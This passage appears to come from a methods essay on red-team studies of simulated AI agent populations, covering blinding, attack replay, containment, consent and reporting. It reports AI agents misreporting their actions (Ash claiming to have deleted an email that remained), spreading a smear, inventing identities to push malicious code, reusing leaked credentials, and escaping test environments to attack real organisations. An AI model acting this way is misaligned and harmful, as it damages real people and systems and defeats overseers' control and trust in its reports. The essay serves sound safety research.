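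Balancing the order doesn't fully remove its effect, because the first session may help people more in one order than in the other. Someone who has attacked the open forum may have learned which agents are gullible, and that would help against the rule. But someone who started with the rule may have learned only how to recruit false witnesses, which is no use in the open forum, where no one asks for them. Comparing only first sessions avoids the problem but discards the rest of the data.

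Using fresh copies of the agents in each session prevents them from remembering earlier attacks. The agent Doug noticed that Shapira had sent the same request to another agent, Mira, and an attacker who returned to the same agents might meet similar suspicion. Human attackers also share tips, so the organisers should ask them not to discuss their attacks until the last session is over.

### Scoring without knowing the arm

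Whoever scores the outcomes shouldn't know which populations had the rule or what kind of attacker they faced. A scorer who expects people to be more cunning than scripts may see a conspiracy in a thread they would have read as idle gossip if they thought a script had started it. It's safer to show the scorer only what the outcome depends on, which here is each agent's response to the fair offer. Even with the labels removed, a scorer who saw a full log could tell from its many confirmation requests that the rule was on.

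Software can read most of that from the record of trades. Agents' own reports are a poor substitute, since Ash claimed to have deleted an email that was still there. But an agent may refuse for a reason unrelated to the lie, such as already owning a drill, and working out the reason takes judgement. Shapira and colleagues describe a test suite called OpenAgentSafety that checks the final state of the system and also has a language model judge what the agent tried to do, though they note that such judges can be unreliable in subtle cases. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) cites advice to use scoring that doesn't depend on one judge, for instance by combining several. On the street, two people and a model could score the same refusals, and the researchers could report how often the scores agreed.

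The attackers can't be blinded in the same way. They have to know the rule, because the claim is about someone who knows it.

### Waiting to see what happens

The researchers should measure the outcome at the end of a two-hour session and again after one day and after three. A lie that has reached only five agents by the end of the session may still be spreading, while 15 agents that have heard one may forget it by morning. In one of Emergence AI's towns, an agent went back to a malicious link about 46 hours after the attack, and the systematic review describes attacks that stay hidden in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session. The researchers should also retest defences at these times, since a promise like Mira's to refuse certain requests may not last.

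Waiting takes more computing time but no more of the attackers' time. The populations with no attacker have to run just as long, because ordinary gossip also builds up over three days.

The researchers have to choose one of the three measurements as the main one in advance. If a rule has no effect and they announce success when any of three independent tests is significant at the 5% level, they will wrongly announce success about 14% of the time. Measurements of the same population aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

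### Replaying the human attacks

A person can attack a given copy of the street only once, so a single success doesn't show whether the attack was reliable or lucky. To find out, the researchers feed the recorded messages into, say, 30 fresh copies. If the attack works in 27 of them, its success rate against this population is probably between 73% and 98%. If it works in three, the range is about 2% to 27%. The original success shouldn't be included in the count, because it may be the reason they chose the attack.

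Researchers should also replay the campaigns that failed. An attack that works 30% of the time will fail in most live sessions, so a study that replayed only the successful campaigns would usually miss it. Replaying all 40 campaigns on 20 copies each takes 800 runs, or about $8,000 at $10 a run. This removes much of the luck from the results, but it can't show what a 41st attacker would have thought of, because the runs still cover only 40 campaigns.

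Since a recording can't respond to a refusal, exact replay will often underestimate what the person could do. The researchers could run a second version in which a model follows the person's plan but adapts the wording. They need to report its results separately because those depend partly on the model's skill. Comparing exact replay with the live sessions can also show how much adapting mattered. If people won 50% of 20 live sessions and exact replays of those campaigns win 20% of the time, much of their success probably came from adapting as they went. The comparison is fair only if it includes the campaigns that failed.

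The last step is to give the new methods to the next simulated attacker, ideally holding back a quarter of them to see whether it finds equivalents by itself. If it does, the next study may need fewer people.

The attacks people find can also be used to build defences. Zhu and Yang recorded the steps by which their automated attacks led agents astray, then built a monitor that intervenes when an agent starts to follow similar steps. The original attack method's success rate fell to 0.0%, other methods' rates fell to near zero, and the agents still did their ordinary tasks. These results are impressive, but a study that uses such a monitor should also have people who know about it attack the agents again.

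### Keeping the test contained

The design so far assumes that the copies can't affect one another or anything outside. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times on seven models, with live internet access and some safeguards switched off. An agent acted against real targets in ten of the runs, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. One agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer rejected it.

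An agent in that evaluation also left account credentials online, and agents in later runs found and used them. The leak was dangerous, and it also damaged the experiment because the runs were no longer independent. On Ruth's street, one copy could leave a message on a public website, and the next copy could learn from it that the accusation was a test.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, but agents sometimes get out of environments that are supposed to be sealed. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet through a faulty set-up and broken into real organisations. The models had been told there was no internet access. One recognised that the systems were real and kept attacking, and another noted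 that it was on the live internet but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The rate is very low, but the incidents show why researchers have to test the barrier themselves.

Official advice has since become more specific. On 16 October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for tests of what they call "super intelligence". (An executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several that would suit the street:

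- Give agents only the access they need, on machines used once and then discarded.
- Block all network connections except those on a short approved list, and monitor those.
- Plant decoys, called canaries, that reveal when an agent has got somewhere it shouldn't be.
- Before restarting after an incident, check that the monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown all work.

The agencies also recommend having both people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them. They recommend using AI systems for this only where an action outside the test couldn't harm critical systems.

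*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published on 12 November 2026, likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends that operators rehearse an emergency shutdown and use credentials that expire quickly. Credentials matter because an agent may have access to many services, and participants in NIST's workshop pointed out that isolating one machine may not stop the agent.

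AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume after it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed its evaluation design.

This guidance is mainly for organisations testing powerful or dangerous systems, and a sealed forum for lending drills is a much smaller risk. The guidance also doesn't settle how to classify harm in a study of manipulation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the US practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. That probably includes an agent deciding by itself to email a journalist about Ruth, but it excludes an agent posting a lie because the attacker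 persuaded it to. A third agent that reads the lie and starts its own campaign is harder to classify. The researchers should log such cases separately, and stop the run if any agent tries to contact someone outside.

The rules are also still developing. In March 2026, NIST reported repeated calls for more guidance on how to study AI systems in the field after release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help develop best practice but says it isn't trying to impose requirements.

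### People who agreed, and people who didn't

The attackers need to know what the researchers will record and how they will use it. Consent has to cover replay and reuse, because someone who agrees to spend two hours attacking a forum may not agree to let a model imitate their methods for years. The researchers should also say how long someone has to withdraw, since it's hard to remove an attack from a model that has already learned from it. Anyone who may find the task distressing needs a way to stop without losing their pay.

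Copying a live population raises a harder problem, because the snapshot contains whatever the agents remember about their principals, and possibly about people who have written to them. If one principal refuses to take part, deleting his agent isn't enough, because another principal's agent may remember that he was ill in March. The simplest solution is to build the population with invented households, though the test will be somewhat less realistic. If real memories are essential, every principal has to agree, and the researchers have to remove details about everyone else.

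Agents may also name people outside the test, as Ash did when it spread an accusation against a named man. The target of a test smear should therefore be an invented trader whose name doesn't match that of any real trader nearby. Outgoing messages should go to a dummy mailbox. If a lie enters a population that people will keep using, the researchers should restore the earlier snapshot rather than rely on a correction, because false claims can persist after the liar leaves.

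Shapira and colleagues say that taking part in their study was voluntary. Their ethics statement is about the concentration of power over AI and doesn't mention consent or an ethics review. They may have had one or both, but a reader can't tell what the participants and principals agreed to.

When the test finds a flaw, the researchers should first tell the people who can fix it. The researchers can agree on a publication date with the platform and the model's developer, then publish the attack's structure and success rate while keeping the working messages private. Other platforms may have the same weakness, so an indefinite delay would leave their users exposed. The US practices also call for sharing incident details with the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

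### What to report

A reader who wants to judge or repeat such a study needs at least the following:

- the claim, the main outcome and the time of measurement, with the date on which the researchers fixed them
- the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits
- the instructions for people and for models, or a detailed description if publishing them would be dangerous
- the models, software, memories and rules in the snapshot
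- the number of populations in each arm, including those with no attacker, and the reason for that number
- how many people attacked, how the organisers recruited and paid them, and how many sessions each did in what order
- the budget for each kind of attacker in time, attempts and money
- successes and failures per attempt, per campaign and per population
- who or what scored the outcomes, and what they knew about the arms
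- which attacks the researchers replayed, on how many copies, and whether the wording could change
- what kept the agents contained, who gave consent, and what went wrong

No published study seems to meet all of these requirements. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* compares exact copies of a population with and without an attack, but its attackers are simulated. *Agents of Chaos* uses human attackers and links to its raw logs, but it has no matched runs without an attack and no replay. OpenAI's work on GPT-Red compares people and models on the same scenarios, but each scenario tests only one agent. Every part of the design already exists, and the main obstacle to combining them is probably the cost of the human sessions.
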